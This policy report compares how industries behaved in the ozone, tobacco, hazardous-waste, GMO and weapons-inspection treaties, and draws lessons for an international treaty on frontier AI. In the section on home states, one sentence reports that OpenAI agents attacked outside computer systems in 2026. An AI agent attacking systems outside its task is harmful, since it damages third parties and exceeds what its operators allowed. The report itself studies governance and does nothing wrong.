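| Hoechst accepts an eventual phase-out, December 1988 | London amendments, June 1990 | 18 months | A German commission had called for a 95% cut |

With the 24-month window that economists used for currency crises, DuPont's change of position in September 1986 counts as a good signal for the signing of the Protocol, but not for its entry into force at the start of 1989, 27 months later. DuPont's phase-out promise came three months too early to count as a good signal for the London amendments. With a slightly longer window, both would count.

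The 1986 signal was also less informative than its twelve-month lead suggests. Anyone following the talks already knew that governments hoped to adopt a protocol in 1987. In September 1986 they learned that the strongest opponents of regulation in the United States would no longer oppose every limit. Because governments had failed to agree on controls in 1985, this news should have raised the estimated probability of an agreement, but that probability was already substantial.

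### Why DuPont changed its position

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit. The collapse of the aerosol market had left American producers with too many plants, and the real price of CFCs had stayed flat for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. Since CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, most customers would pay the higher price, but only if governments removed the cheaper product from the market. Oye and Maxwell (1994) argue in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* that regulation is most stable in such cases, where the regulated companies benefit and many others share the cost.

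Profit does not explain when DuPont changed its position, however. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont had identified the main substitutes by 1980. Yet that year it organised a lobby against regulation, and soon afterwards it ended its research on substitutes. In 1987 it objected to cuts that would have created a market for substitutes sooner. CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue, so DuPont could have afforded to change its position years earlier.

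European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. Parson rejects this story, which he traces to two researchers' interviews with executives at ICI, a DuPont competitor. He says the key advances came after early 1988, when the companies already knew they would have to cut production.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. The counts were low and flat before 1987. Patents on the substitutes then rose by about 400% relative to similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, or by 135% with a more cautious method. The rise was gradual. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed.

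Dialogue Earth offers some evidence on the other side, noting that in 1980 DuPont patented a way of making HFC-134a, the leading CFC substitute for refrigerators. But producers still had to test the chemical's toxicity, redesign equipment and cut costs. In his letter, Shultz said he thought industry could manage the first 20% cut with existing products and methods, but would need new substitutes for the next 30%. The alternatives that *The AI Risk Spectrum* credits for the treaty's success were therefore identifiable but not yet ready for use.

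DuPont said it followed the science. This explanation best fits March 1988, when the company reversed a refusal within weeks and the only major event in between was the panel's announcement. Even then, the company had other reasons to hurry. Its officials expected governments to tighten the Protocol, and its vice-president for external affairs warned that a competitor might announce a phase-out first and take the credit.

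Science explains less about DuPont's change of position in September 1986. The company's review in June alarmed its scientists, but its public statement still stressed uncertainty, and Atochem and ICI drew a different conclusion from the same research. The discovery of the ozone hole probably influenced DuPont more through its effect on American regulators and the public than as scientific evidence.

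The threat of American regulation fits the timing of DuPont's change best. The threat was weak from 1981 to 1985, when DuPont did nothing, and strong in 1986, when DuPont acted within months. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate any substance that it could "reasonably" expect to harm the ozone layer, so the agency did not have to wait for proof. The court order required it to publish a proposed decision by 1 May 1987 and a final one by 1 November. Bills in Congress would have cut American production by up to 95%. Shultz called unilateral American controls the "worst possible outcome" for industry, and DuPont had already lost business to Europe because of such controls in 1978.

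This also explains why DuPont asked for a treaty rather than only opposing the EPA, as it had in 1980. By 1986 a court was enforcing the agency's deadlines, and international negotiations offered a way to bind European producers too. The result suited the companies, because the court's first deadline moved to December 1987, after the Protocol was signed, and the EPA then proposed national rules that matched it. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reports that the Alliance praised these rules, which were weaker than the 95% cut the EPA's head had once wanted.

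Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty cannot easily explain DuPont's change of position, because the State Department made them a negotiating aim only in November 1986. But they probably helped to keep the company's support. Maxwell and Briscoe say DuPont's support for the final text depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it. Dugoua argues that the trade limits made the Protocol binding in practice, since a country that stayed out would lose access to other members' markets.

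DuPont was mostly responding to its government, and this supports the response claim. The science and the prospect of new markets made that response easier, and the company's support then helped American negotiators defend the treaty against opponents in Washington.

### What carries over to AI

The AI industry resembles the ozone case in several ways. A few companies dominate the industry, and the largest are American. They fear national rules that would leave foreign competitors unregulated, though those competitors are now Chinese rather than European. American states have also acted first, as Oregon did when it banned CFC sprays in the 1970s. DuPont's 1975 promise resembles AI developers' safety promises today, such as OpenAI's statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control. DuPont took 13 years to honour its promise, partly because nobody outside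 the company could say when the condition had been met.

The most important difference is that DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell the same customers other refrigerants. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides access to AI models, and no other product does the same work without the same risks. The closest substitute is a less capable model, which developers could keep selling while slowing work on its successors.

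Pacing therefore resembles the limit that DuPont accepted in 1986 more than the phase-out it promised in 1988. A limit on growth lets the leading producers keep their existing business, so some of them unsurprisingly support it. Their support is little evidence of whether they would accept deeper restrictions. DuPont's support for a phase-out became credible when it began spending heavily on replacements, more than $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. No comparable investment could show that an AI developer was preparing to leave the frontier.

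A reliable way of controlling very capable models might one day play the role that CFC substitutes did, because companies that had it could profit from rules requiring it. Dugoua's results suggest that binding limits can speed up research on substitutes. But chemists in 1987 knew which molecules to try, whereas alignment researchers have no comparable list of methods.

The American government's role has also reversed since 1986, when it wanted much deeper cuts than the companies did and the companies moved towards its position. In 2026 the companies have asked for more regulation than the White House will accept. No federal law obliges an agency to regulate frontier AI on reasonable suspicion of harm, and no court has set a deadline for doing so. Because the American government was already leading the ozone negotiations, the twelve-month lead time in that case gives no reason to expect an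 AI treaty within a year of the companies' statements in September 2026.

CFCs also had little strategic value, since making more refrigerant gave a country no military advantage over its rivals. But some American officials wanted only to freeze halons, a related group of fire-fighting chemicals, rather than reduce them, because they had defence uses. Governments see military uses throughout advanced AI, so a similar exemption could cover most of what a treaty was meant to control.

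An AI agreement could use trade limits like those in the ozone agreements if its members sold advanced chips, which a few companies supply, only to countries that joined. The United States currently restricts chip sales to China whatever China does about AI safety, so China has no reason to accept limits on its AI in return for access.

Verification would also be harder for a treaty on frontier AI. Governments could count CFCs in tonnes, and the American officials who insisted on mandatory verification were the ones who wanted to stop the ozone treaty. Benedick thought it desirable but refused to make it a condition of signing. An AI treaty could not put the question off as the ozone treaty did, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive lead.

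## Treaties agreed despite industry opposition

DuPont accepted a global limit on CFCs a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. But governments concluded treaties on tobacco, hazardous waste and genetically modified organisms while most of the companies affected still opposed them. A forecaster who waited for industry support before predicting a treaty would have missed all three. The United States, where many of those companies were based, has not become a party to any of them.

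### Tobacco and the WHO

The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control was the World Health Organization's (WHO) first use of its power to make treaties. Tobacco companies had been working against the WHO since long before formal negotiations opened in October 2000. Lawsuits in the United States had forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, which the WHO asked a committee of outside experts to study.

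The committee's report, WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (July 2000), found that the companies saw the WHO as one of their foremost enemies. They had tried to cut its tobacco control budgets, turn other UN agencies against it and persuade developing countries that smoking was a rich-world concern. They often worked through scientists and institutes whose tobacco funding they kept secret. At a 1988 meeting in Boca Raton, Florida, Philip Morris executives allegedly planned to "contain, neutralise and reorient" the WHO's work on smoking. The company admitted the meeting took place but denied that this was its purpose, according to Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*.

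The committee thought it reasonable to believe that this campaign had caused significant harm, though it could not estimate how many lives were lost. That judgment deserves some caution because the WHO was investigating its own opponents. The evidence of the companies' tactics is stronger because it comes from their own files.

Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, used 1,366 files of the same kind to study the campaign against the treaty itself. British American Tobacco (BAT) argued that the WHO had no authority to negotiate such a treaty, although two legal analyses BAT had commissioned concluded that the WHO did. The companies also worked through a tobacco growers' association. A BAT executive wrote that the association should appear to work at "extreme arms length" while BAT stayed in the "driver's seat".

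Consultants for Philip Morris sorted governments into leaders, supporters, swing states and states that might veto or weaken the treaty. The companies then concentrated on the governments most open to their arguments, and Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia became their most useful allies. They also tried to gain time by asking for more consultation and for studies of the treaty's economic effects.

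These tactics failed for several reasons. The World Bank had reported in 1999 that tobacco control would benefit most economies, which weakened the companies' main argument. The expert committee exposed the companies' methods three months before formal talks began. Groups of WHO member states formed alliances early, and campaign groups published a bulletin at the negotiating sessions. Governments adopted the treaty unanimously on 21 May 2003, and it came into force in 2005.

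The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control has fairly strong requirements. Parties must put health warnings on at least 30% of the main faces of cigarette packs within three years, and must ban tobacco advertising within five years as far as their constitutions allow. But the treaty has no enforcement mechanism, according to The Examination's *How industry capture of Filipino officials helped deadlock global tobacco control negotiations*. China joined even though its government owns the country's dominant tobacco company, and it has not banned smoking in indoor public places, which the treaty requires.

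### Project Cerberus and Philip Morris's two positions

During the talks, BAT, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International planned a substitute for the treaty: a worldwide voluntary code on marketing, with an independent body to audit compliance. They also meant to draw attention towards preventing smoking by young people. *Project Cerberus* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008) traces the plan from 1999 to 2001. The companies announced the code in September 2001 without the audit body. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quotes Gro Harlem Brundtland, who led the WHO, as saying she had seen "no evidence that tobacco companies are capable of self-regulation".

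Project Cerberus suggests that forecasters can test the self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began planning in September 2026 by checking whether independent auditing remains in the plan from the first announcement to the final rules. The comparison is inexact because the AI companies, unlike the tobacco companies, were also asking for a mandatory national law at the time.

Philip Morris took part in Project Cerberus while telling the public that it broadly sympathised with the treaty. Weishaar and colleagues found that this public stance caused friction with the other companies, which opposed the treaty openly. They also found that Philip Morris wanted outside allies because they could "be more aggressive" in opposing the treaty.

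The company's dealings with the US government also conflicted with its public position. In 2001 Philip Morris urged the Bush administration to seek 11 deletions from the draft. Yeoman (2003) reported in *Secondhand Diplomacy* that the company gave $57,764 to the Republican Party a month after sending its letter. A week later the administration ordered its chief negotiator, Thomas Novotny, to back down at the talks in Geneva, and the American delegation began arguing for 10 of the 11 deletions. Mark Berlind, the company's legislative counsel, denied any connection between the donation and the change. The timing is suspicious, but a new administration that disliked regulation might have wanted the same deletions anyway.

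Philip Morris, however, supported a tobacco treaty with many mandatory provisions, according to an internal company analysis. The analysis described the company's positions as, "if anything", to the left of those of the Bush administration, which preferred a voluntary approach. Three members of Congress published the passage in *Bush Administration Urged to Stop Tactics to Weaken International Tobacco Treaty* (2003). One of them, Senator Richard Durbin, told Altman twenty years later that he could not recall large companies pleading for regulation.

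Philip Morris may therefore have sincerely accepted a treaty with minimum standards while working to remove the parts that would cost it most. Berlind said the company wanted "a strong treaty that can be ratified by every country", with provisions that were "widely agreed upon", according to CorpWatch's *Bush Tries to Weaken Tobacco Treaty*. These aims conflict, because a treaty that every country would ratify can be no stronger than the most reluctant government allows. Anthropic's offer to pause if every other frontier developer verifiably did the same also depends on universal participation. That condition is better justified, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind, while a country can reduce smoking whatever its neighbours do.

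Philip Morris publicly expressed support for a treaty while trying to weaken it. The treaty followed within a few years, so a score based on public statements would count the company as a good signal. Outsiders learned what it was doing only because of litigation, leaks and a congressional inquiry, and American lobbying forms would not have revealed it.

The American government was still trying to weaken the WHO tobacco treaty after negotiators had agreed a draft. In April 2003 it asked for a right to opt out of any provision. The Dominican Republic was the only other country to object to the draft, according to California Healthline's *United States Seeks Changes to WHO Tobacco Treaty*. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids argued that a strong treaty without an American signature was better than a weak one with it. The other governments left the draft unchanged. The United States voted for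 it, then signed it in 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate for approval.

### Hazardous waste

In the 1980s companies in rich countries began shipping toxic waste to poor ones, where disposal cost far less. In 1988 Guinea-Bissau briefly agreed to take 15 million tonnes for $600 million, four times its national product. Most governments wanted to ban this trade. The Basel Convention of 1989 instead let it continue if the exporter notified the receiving country and got its written consent. *The Basel Ban* (Puckett, 1997) recounts that an Italian waste trader said on Swiss television that getting one official's signature was no problem.

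Puckett worked for Greenpeace and later for the Basel Action Network, which campaigned for a ban. His account is partisan about the opponents' motives but unusually detailed about how the ban's supporters won.

Developing countries failed to get a global ban in 1989, so they relied on national and regional ones. Three countries had banned waste imports by 1986, 33 by 1988 and 88 by 1992. Traders responded by relabelling the waste as material for recycling. In Greenpeace's records, the share of shipments supposedly meant for further use rose from 36% in 1980–1988 to 89% in 1993, so a ban that exempted recycling would have stopped very little of the trade.

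The parties met in Geneva in March 1994. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, said it would negotiate only the starting date of a full ban, and China asked to co-sponsor its proposal. The group also signalled that it would call a vote if necessary, and it had the two-thirds majority it needed. *A Victory for Environment and Justice* (Puckett and Fogel, 1994) describes how the opposing governments then gave way. Denmark had already broken with the rest of the European Union. The Netherlands gave way because it could not defend its position to its own citizens. Italy offered a new text that looked like the EU's earlier proposal but was stricter than any of the others, so European governments could change sides without embarrassment. Germany, the largest exporter, gave way once it was outnumbered, and Britain followed.

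That left Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, which was attending as an observer. They had little to offer except their agreement to avoid a vote. In return they got a delay until the end of 1997 for waste sent for recycling, and the 65 parties adopted the ban by consensus.

Opponents then argued that a decision of the parties was not legally binding, so supporters had to pass a formal amendment to the treaty in 1995. This time the industry was better organised. About 30 Indian industrialists came wearing "Recycle Now" badges, and India, Brazil, the Philippines and South Korea argued against the ban. The amendment still passed by consensus. A leaked State Department memo from early 1995 had advised the United States to "work quietly on some issues" and let countries such as Senegal take the lead.

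Industry had more success delaying the ban. The Bureau of International Recycling, a trade association, set up a $250,000 legal fund to argue that scrap was not "waste". Attendance at the technical group that defined hazardous waste rose from 20 or 30 people to 159, of whom 49 came from industry. Opponents also disputed how many ratifications the amendment needed, a question the parties settled only at their tenth conference, according to Basel Action Network's *Ban Amendment*. Croatia provided the final ratification in September 2019, and the ban took effect that December, 24 years after governments adopted it.

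The ban prohibits hazardous waste exports from members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the EU and Liechtenstein to all other countries. It binds only the parties that have accepted it, and 98 had done so when it took effect. Puckett says known shipments from rich countries fell sharply soon after 1994, so the decision seems to have changed behaviour long before it had full legal force. He also found that most of the remaining trade came from the United States, Canada and Australia.

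The growth in national import bans would have been a better predictor of the global ban than anything the waste industry said. Governments that had failed to get a global ban in 1989 went on banning imports at home, which showed that they still wanted one and would bear its costs.

### Genetically modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol governs trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds and grain. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 1995 to negotiate it and planned to finish in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but the talks there collapsed.

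Industry lobbied through the Global Industry Coalition, which claimed to represent more than 2,200 firms (Multinational Monitor, 1999). Its closest allies were six grain-exporting countries known as the Miami Group: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. About 125 other countries had agreed on a text, but decisions required consensus, so the six could block it. Pomerance, an American official at the talks, wrote that his government preferred failure to a proposal that would have restricted trade through "unworkable procedures" (Pomerance, 2013).

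The delay did not help the industry much. Chee, in *Delayed, but better, Biosafety Protocol*, argues that growing public concern about genetically modified food after the collapse made a better agreement possible. The chairman, Juan Mayr of Colombia, brought spokespeople from the negotiating blocs together at a round table. Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000, although most people had expected another failure, according to IISD's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*. The protocol came into force in September 2003.

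The Miami Group got much of what it wanted. Exporters must obtain consent before first shipping a modified organism, such as seed, that farmers will release into the environment. Grain for food, animal feed or processing faces a lighter procedure, and exporters need only declare in the shipping documents that it "may contain" modified organisms. The United States had argued for a similar distinction. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000) reports that the parties gave importing countries the right to act as a precaution but postponed rules on liability for damage.

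The United States helped to weaken the protocol but still did not join it. Only parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity may join, and the Senate has never approved the convention. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign the convention in 1992, partly because the biotechnology industry was worried about patents.

### Does opposition keep the home state out?

| Treaty | Negotiation | Adoption to entry into force | United States | Other states whose industries or governments resisted |
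|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco convention | October 2000 to May 2003 | 21 months | Signed, never ratified | Britain, Germany and Japan joined |
| Hazardous waste ban | December 1992 to September 1995 | 24 years | Outside the whole convention | Britain and Germany joined; Australia, Canada and Japan had not by 2019 |
| Cartagena Protocol | July 1996 to January 2000 | 43 months | Outside the parent convention | Uruguay joined later; Argentina, Australia, Canada and Chile did not |

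These cases suggest that industry opposition does not stop a treaty but can keep the companies' home country from joining. The United States stayed out in all three cases, while European countries and Japan joined despite having companies at stake. Britain ratified the tobacco convention although BAT was based there, and Japan did so although its government owned a large share of Japan Tobacco. Germany accepted the waste ban although it was the largest exporter.

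The American record has explanations besides industry opposition. The Senate's two-thirds rule makes ratification hard, and the United States often stays out of agreements it helped negotiate, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In the waste case, the Senate consented to the original convention. According to The Environmental Forum (2021), Congress never passed the laws needed to carry it out, although American law already met most of its requirements. American businesses had been ambivalent about joining, so their opposition alone does not explain the failure.

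The Montreal Protocol on ozone supports the pattern, since the United States ratified it after American industry had accepted a limit. But the sample is only four treaties. If the United States had joined one of them at random, there would have been a one-in-four chance of it being the one with industry support.

These three cases are also weak evidence of whether opposition can stop a treaty, because governments agreed a treaty in all three. In 2001, governments abandoned a draft inspection protocol for biological weapons after the United States rejected it. Industry and home-state opposition would look more powerful if the cases included failures like that one.

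Company positions may therefore predict which states will join a treaty better than they predict whether one will be agreed. In these cases, states that wanted protection drove the negotiations, and the best predictors of agreement were their national laws, their unity as a bloc and their willingness to outvote opponents.

### Why an AI treaty would need the home states

States without a large industry could make these treaties work because much of the harm happened on their territory. They could refuse shipments of waste, require papers for imported grain or put warnings on cigarettes sold in their shops. Limits on frontier AI would have to apply where companies train the models, and most of the companies that train the most capable models are American or Chinese. If neither country joined, a legally binding agreement could still leave most frontier developers free to continue. If only one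 joined, its developers would fear falling behind the other's.

A coalition of other states can't easily keep the danger out at their borders either. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems in 2026 reached them without needing any government's permission. Companies also use their strongest models for their own research before selling them, so a ban on sales would not stop a model from improving its successors inside a laboratory.

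Opposition from American companies would be a worse sign for an AI treaty than it was for the tobacco treaty. Campaigners could accept a tobacco treaty without the United States because it would still protect most of the world's smokers, but a frontier AI treaty without the United States would not cover most of the companies it is meant to regulate. Support from American companies is a weaker sign in the other direction, because the White House can still refuse, as it did in September 2026.

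### Market access

The main counter-argument is that a treaty can bind companies whose home state stays out. Philip Morris must print health warnings in every member country of the tobacco convention that requires them. American grain exporters must follow the Cartagena rules when they sell to members, regardless of the US position on the protocol. The Basel Convention goes further and forbids its members to trade hazardous waste with non-members unless they have a separate agreement. In 2019 its members also brought most plastic waste under the convention, over the objections of the United States and two American trade associations (Common Dreams, 2019). By 2021, American businesses were reconsidering ratification because of the growing risk of trade barriers, according to The Environmental Forum. Exclusion from trade can therefore change an industry's position after a treaty exists, whereas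 a forecaster would look for that change beforehand.

The EU's AI Act already works in a similar way, because it applies to models sold in Europe wherever companies train them. A group of governments with large markets could go further by barring any model whose developer had not admitted outside evaluators during training. This would impose a condition on training without the consent of the developer's home state.

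A developer could respond by leaving the market, as Altman briefly suggested in 2023 that OpenAI might do. That threat is much less credible against a coalition of many rich countries than against the EU alone, but Chinese developers have a large market at home. People can also download and run a model without buying anything from its developer once the weights are published.

A treaty that included the Netherlands could in principle also put pressure on developers outside it by denying equipment to the chipmakers that supply them, because the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips is Dutch. But Dutch export controls have so far followed American policy towards China, and using them against American developers would mean a direct conflict with Washington. No government faced such a conflict when it required warnings on cigarette packs.

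## Chemical, biological and nuclear inspections: how the inspected companies behaved

An AI treaty with verification would probably send international inspectors into company premises, which the treaties on tobacco, hazardous waste and modified organisms did not do. Governments have tried to arrange such inspections for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the companies affected behaved differently each time. Chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped to write its inspection rules. American drug companies accepted only some of the inspections proposed for biological weapons, and the US government then rejected the whole plan. Governments had created the nuclear inspectorate more than a decade before industrial worries in West Germany and Japan led to limits on what inspectors could see.

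### The chemical industry changes sides

Some American chemical companies made poison gas during the First World War. The industry then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, the companies' attitude changed because of the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced them that military work could badly damage their image.

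The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's main American lobby, began supporting talks on a global ban in 1978. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They wanted to influence the treaty rather than have it imposed on them, and they knew that opposing it would look terrible.

*The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide that the UN research institute UNIDIR wrote during the negotiations, dates the industry's interest later, to 1986–87, when the talks sped up and a treaty suddenly seemed achievable. Both accounts could be right, since general support in 1978 required little of the companies.

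The CMA's board formally endorsed the treaty on 12 October 1987. Two months earlier, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had accepted inspections at short notice with no right of refusal. The United States had proposed these in 1984, and disagreement over them had held up the talks for years. The companies made their firmest commitment just after governments had removed this main obstacle, which supports the claim that companies were responding to governments. The CMA also attached conditions to its support. It wanted protection for confidential information and opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian plants.

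### Canberra and the trial inspections

In March 1989 the United States and Australia proposed a conference of governments and chemical companies to discuss trade in the ingredients of chemical weapons. Many developing countries suspected a plan for export controls that would hold back their industries, so the organisers changed the subject to support for the treaty. Delegations from 66 countries met company representatives in Canberra that September.

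The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers, who had previously disagreed about inspections, promised to help achieve a global ban on chemical weapons. In his *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons* (1989), Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, gave them a commercial reason to help, saying that honest traders were more likely to come under suspicion without a treaty.

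The conference also led to an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators. By then many governments were running trial inspections at their own chemical plants and reporting the results. Greco (1991) reviewed these reports in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* and noted that secrets were easiest to protect when inspectors and plant staff cooperated. Britain held four trials at military sites and concluded that inspectors could check even places that stored nuclear weapons without learning secrets.

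Trial inspections let companies replace a general fear of espionage with a list of things to cover or keep out of the records. Fred Webber, the CMA's president, told senators in 1997 that his industry had at first shared many of the worries of the treaty's critics. The industry then put the inspection rules through "live-fire tests over and over again", according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*.

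By June 1991 the CMA had reversed its position on wider checks. With its foreign counterparts, it asked negotiators to extend inspections from the mostly Western plants that handled the listed chemicals to any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, with inspectors choosing among them at random. This would have spread the burden to competitors in other countries, but it would also have made it harder for a government to cheat by using an ordinary factory. Negotiators widened the inspections, though by less than the companies had asked. The US government had liked the proposal at first, but came to want narrower inspections than the companies did because it worried that routine visits would expose sensitive military sites.

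### Protecting trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to the risk they pose and how much industry uses them. It applies the heaviest controls to Schedule 1, which contains chemical weapons themselves and their closest ingredients. A fourth group covers other organic chemicals that companies make in large quantities. The Office of Technology Assessment summarised the limits on routine inspections:

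| Chemicals at the site | Notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | Set in an agreement for each site |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Inspectors may make no more than two routine visits a year to a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site. A member state can also request a challenge inspection of any site it suspects, listed or not. The main protection in a challenge inspection is "managed access", in which the inspection team first negotiates with the host government over which places it may enter and what it may do there. Companies can cover sensitive equipment, but the host government must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way.

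The treaty has a separate annex on confidential information, with the same legal force as the main text. In the draft that Greco studied, inspectors could collect only what they needed and had to sign secrecy agreements that continued after they left the job.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought inspections might increase the threat of industrial espionage only slightly, because spies had many other methods. Early experience supports this. DFAT's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* reports that every inspection had gone smoothly and that the authorities had protected confidential information. However, DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, had promoted the treaty and was unlikely to publicise problems.

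### Getting the treaty through the Senate

The Senate voted on the convention three and a half years after President Clinton submitted it in 1993. Opponents said they were defending American business. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called the treaty a burden to companies and suggested that the Chemical Manufacturers Association supported it partly in the hope of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. A chemical executive said that every senator he visited seemed surprised that his industry supported the treaty (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

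By then the companies had a stronger commercial reason than reputation to support the treaty. It restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out, and Clinton (1997) warned that this could cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales if the United States stayed out. That was a small part of the industry's $60 billion of exports, but staying out would cost money too. Supporters also conceded that the government would need a warrant to search a business that refused an inspection.

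The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). It would have failed if eight supporters had voted against it. Former presidents Bush and Ford also campaigned for it, so nobody can say how many votes the companies won. But the companies' support made it hard to argue that the treaty would ruin them, and it probably mattered more in getting the treaty ratified than in getting governments to agree on it.

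### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no formal means of checking compliance (Tucker 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*). The Soviet Union joined the treaty but ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 1995 governments began negotiating a supplementary protocol to add verification. By 2001 the draft had three main parts: declarations from the most relevant sites, visits to declared sites, and challenge investigations of suspected violations.

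The American drug industry's lobby, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), set out its position in an August 2000 joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000), in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, reported that both groups accepted annual declarations and challenge investigations but disagreed about visits to sites not suspected of violations. The Federation considered these visits essential, while PhRMA thought they did too little good to justify the risk to trade secrets and companies' reputations.

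PhRMA had urged the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, so it did not object to international inspectors in principle. Biological inspections posed a greater risk to its members, because a single strain of bacteria can represent much of a company's investment and an inspector could carry off a sample too small to see. Congress estimated that losing a strain could cost a company billions. A badly handled Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994, under a separate agreement, had also made the industry wary.

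Industry officials also argued that routine visits would not catch violators. A weapons maker with advance notice could clean its equipment with bleach, according to Seachrist, who covered the dispute for BioWorld. Supporters of the protocol were less concerned with catching a violation during a visit than with deterring one. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), a journal on chemical and biological weapons, argued that declarations, visits and investigations would reinforce one another and make any government planning to cheat less certain of escaping notice.

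The talks collapsed after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments on 25 July 2001 that the United States could not support the draft. He said it would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

Accounts differ on how far the industry was responsible for the US withdrawal. BioCentury's *Bush revisits biowarfare treaty* (2001) said that companies' fear of espionage had prompted it, but Mahley denied that lobbying was decisive, according to USINFO (2001). His denial is self-interested, but other evidence supports it. PhRMA had accepted two of the three main parts of the draft, whereas the US government rejected all of it. The government also feared exposing its own biodefence research, according to The CBW Conventions Bulletin (December 2001). In 2010 Mahley called the Chemical Weapons Convention an "albatross"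 around the neck of the biological talks because it had become a model for them, according to Dando and Whitby (2025).

The industry still contributed to the failure. Its demands for managed access helped weaken the proposed inspections, which made it easier for the government to say that the protocol would not work. The two sides had also carried out few trial visits. Drug industry experts planned their own trial inspections only later, in a project run by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which cited the chemical industry's example.

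### Nuclear safeguards

Governments approved the IAEA's founding statute in October 1956, and it came into force the following July. At first the agency's inspections covered only particular plants or shipments of material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required countries without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all the nuclear material in their peaceful industries.

West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries to compete with American suppliers. Their companies feared that inspectors would pass designs to competitors and interrupt production. They also complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require inspections in countries that already had nuclear weapons. The United States responded by volunteering its civilian plants for inspection. West Germany and Japan signed the treaty but did not ratify it until the mid-1970s, after securing acceptable inspection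 terms.

A committee of governments wrote those terms in 1970 and 1971 in a model agreement known as INFCIRC/153. It adopted an approach that researchers at West Germany's Karlsruhe nuclear centre had championed, under which inspectors follow the flow of material without studying the whole plant. Their basic calculation is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

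If more material is unaccounted for than measurement error can explain, some may have gone missing. To check the figures, inspectors need the plant's records and measurements from a few "strategic points", and the agreement normally limits routine inspections to these. A government can also reject individual inspectors, send its own officials to accompany those it accepts, and have inspectors examine sensitive design information on its premises.

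These limits protected companies' secrets well. Greco found that the few cases of alleged misconduct by IAEA staff were not very significant. But he warned that excessive secrecy could undermine confidence in arms control. By then, the IAEA's main problem was giving early warning of weapons programmes. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, people questioned whether inspectors would have detected its misuse in time, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for additional agreements that gave inspectors wider access.

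Industry was only partly responsible for the narrow rules, since many governments also disliked foreign inspectors on sovereignty grounds. But industrial secrecy gave those governments a respectable argument, and the resulting limits lasted for a quarter of a century.

### Whether companies or governments moved first

| Inspections | Company position | What governments had already done | What the companies changed |
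|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | General support in 1978, formal endorsement in 1987 | Discussed a ban since 1968; Soviet Union had just accepted intrusive inspections | Strength and design of inspections, and probably US ratification |
| Biological | Accepted challenge investigations but not routine visits in 2000 | Banned the weapons in 1972; negotiated verification since 1995 | Weakened the draft; probably did not decide the US rejection |
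| Nuclear | Pressed for narrow access before 1971 | Created the IAEA in 1957; agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 | Strength of inspections |

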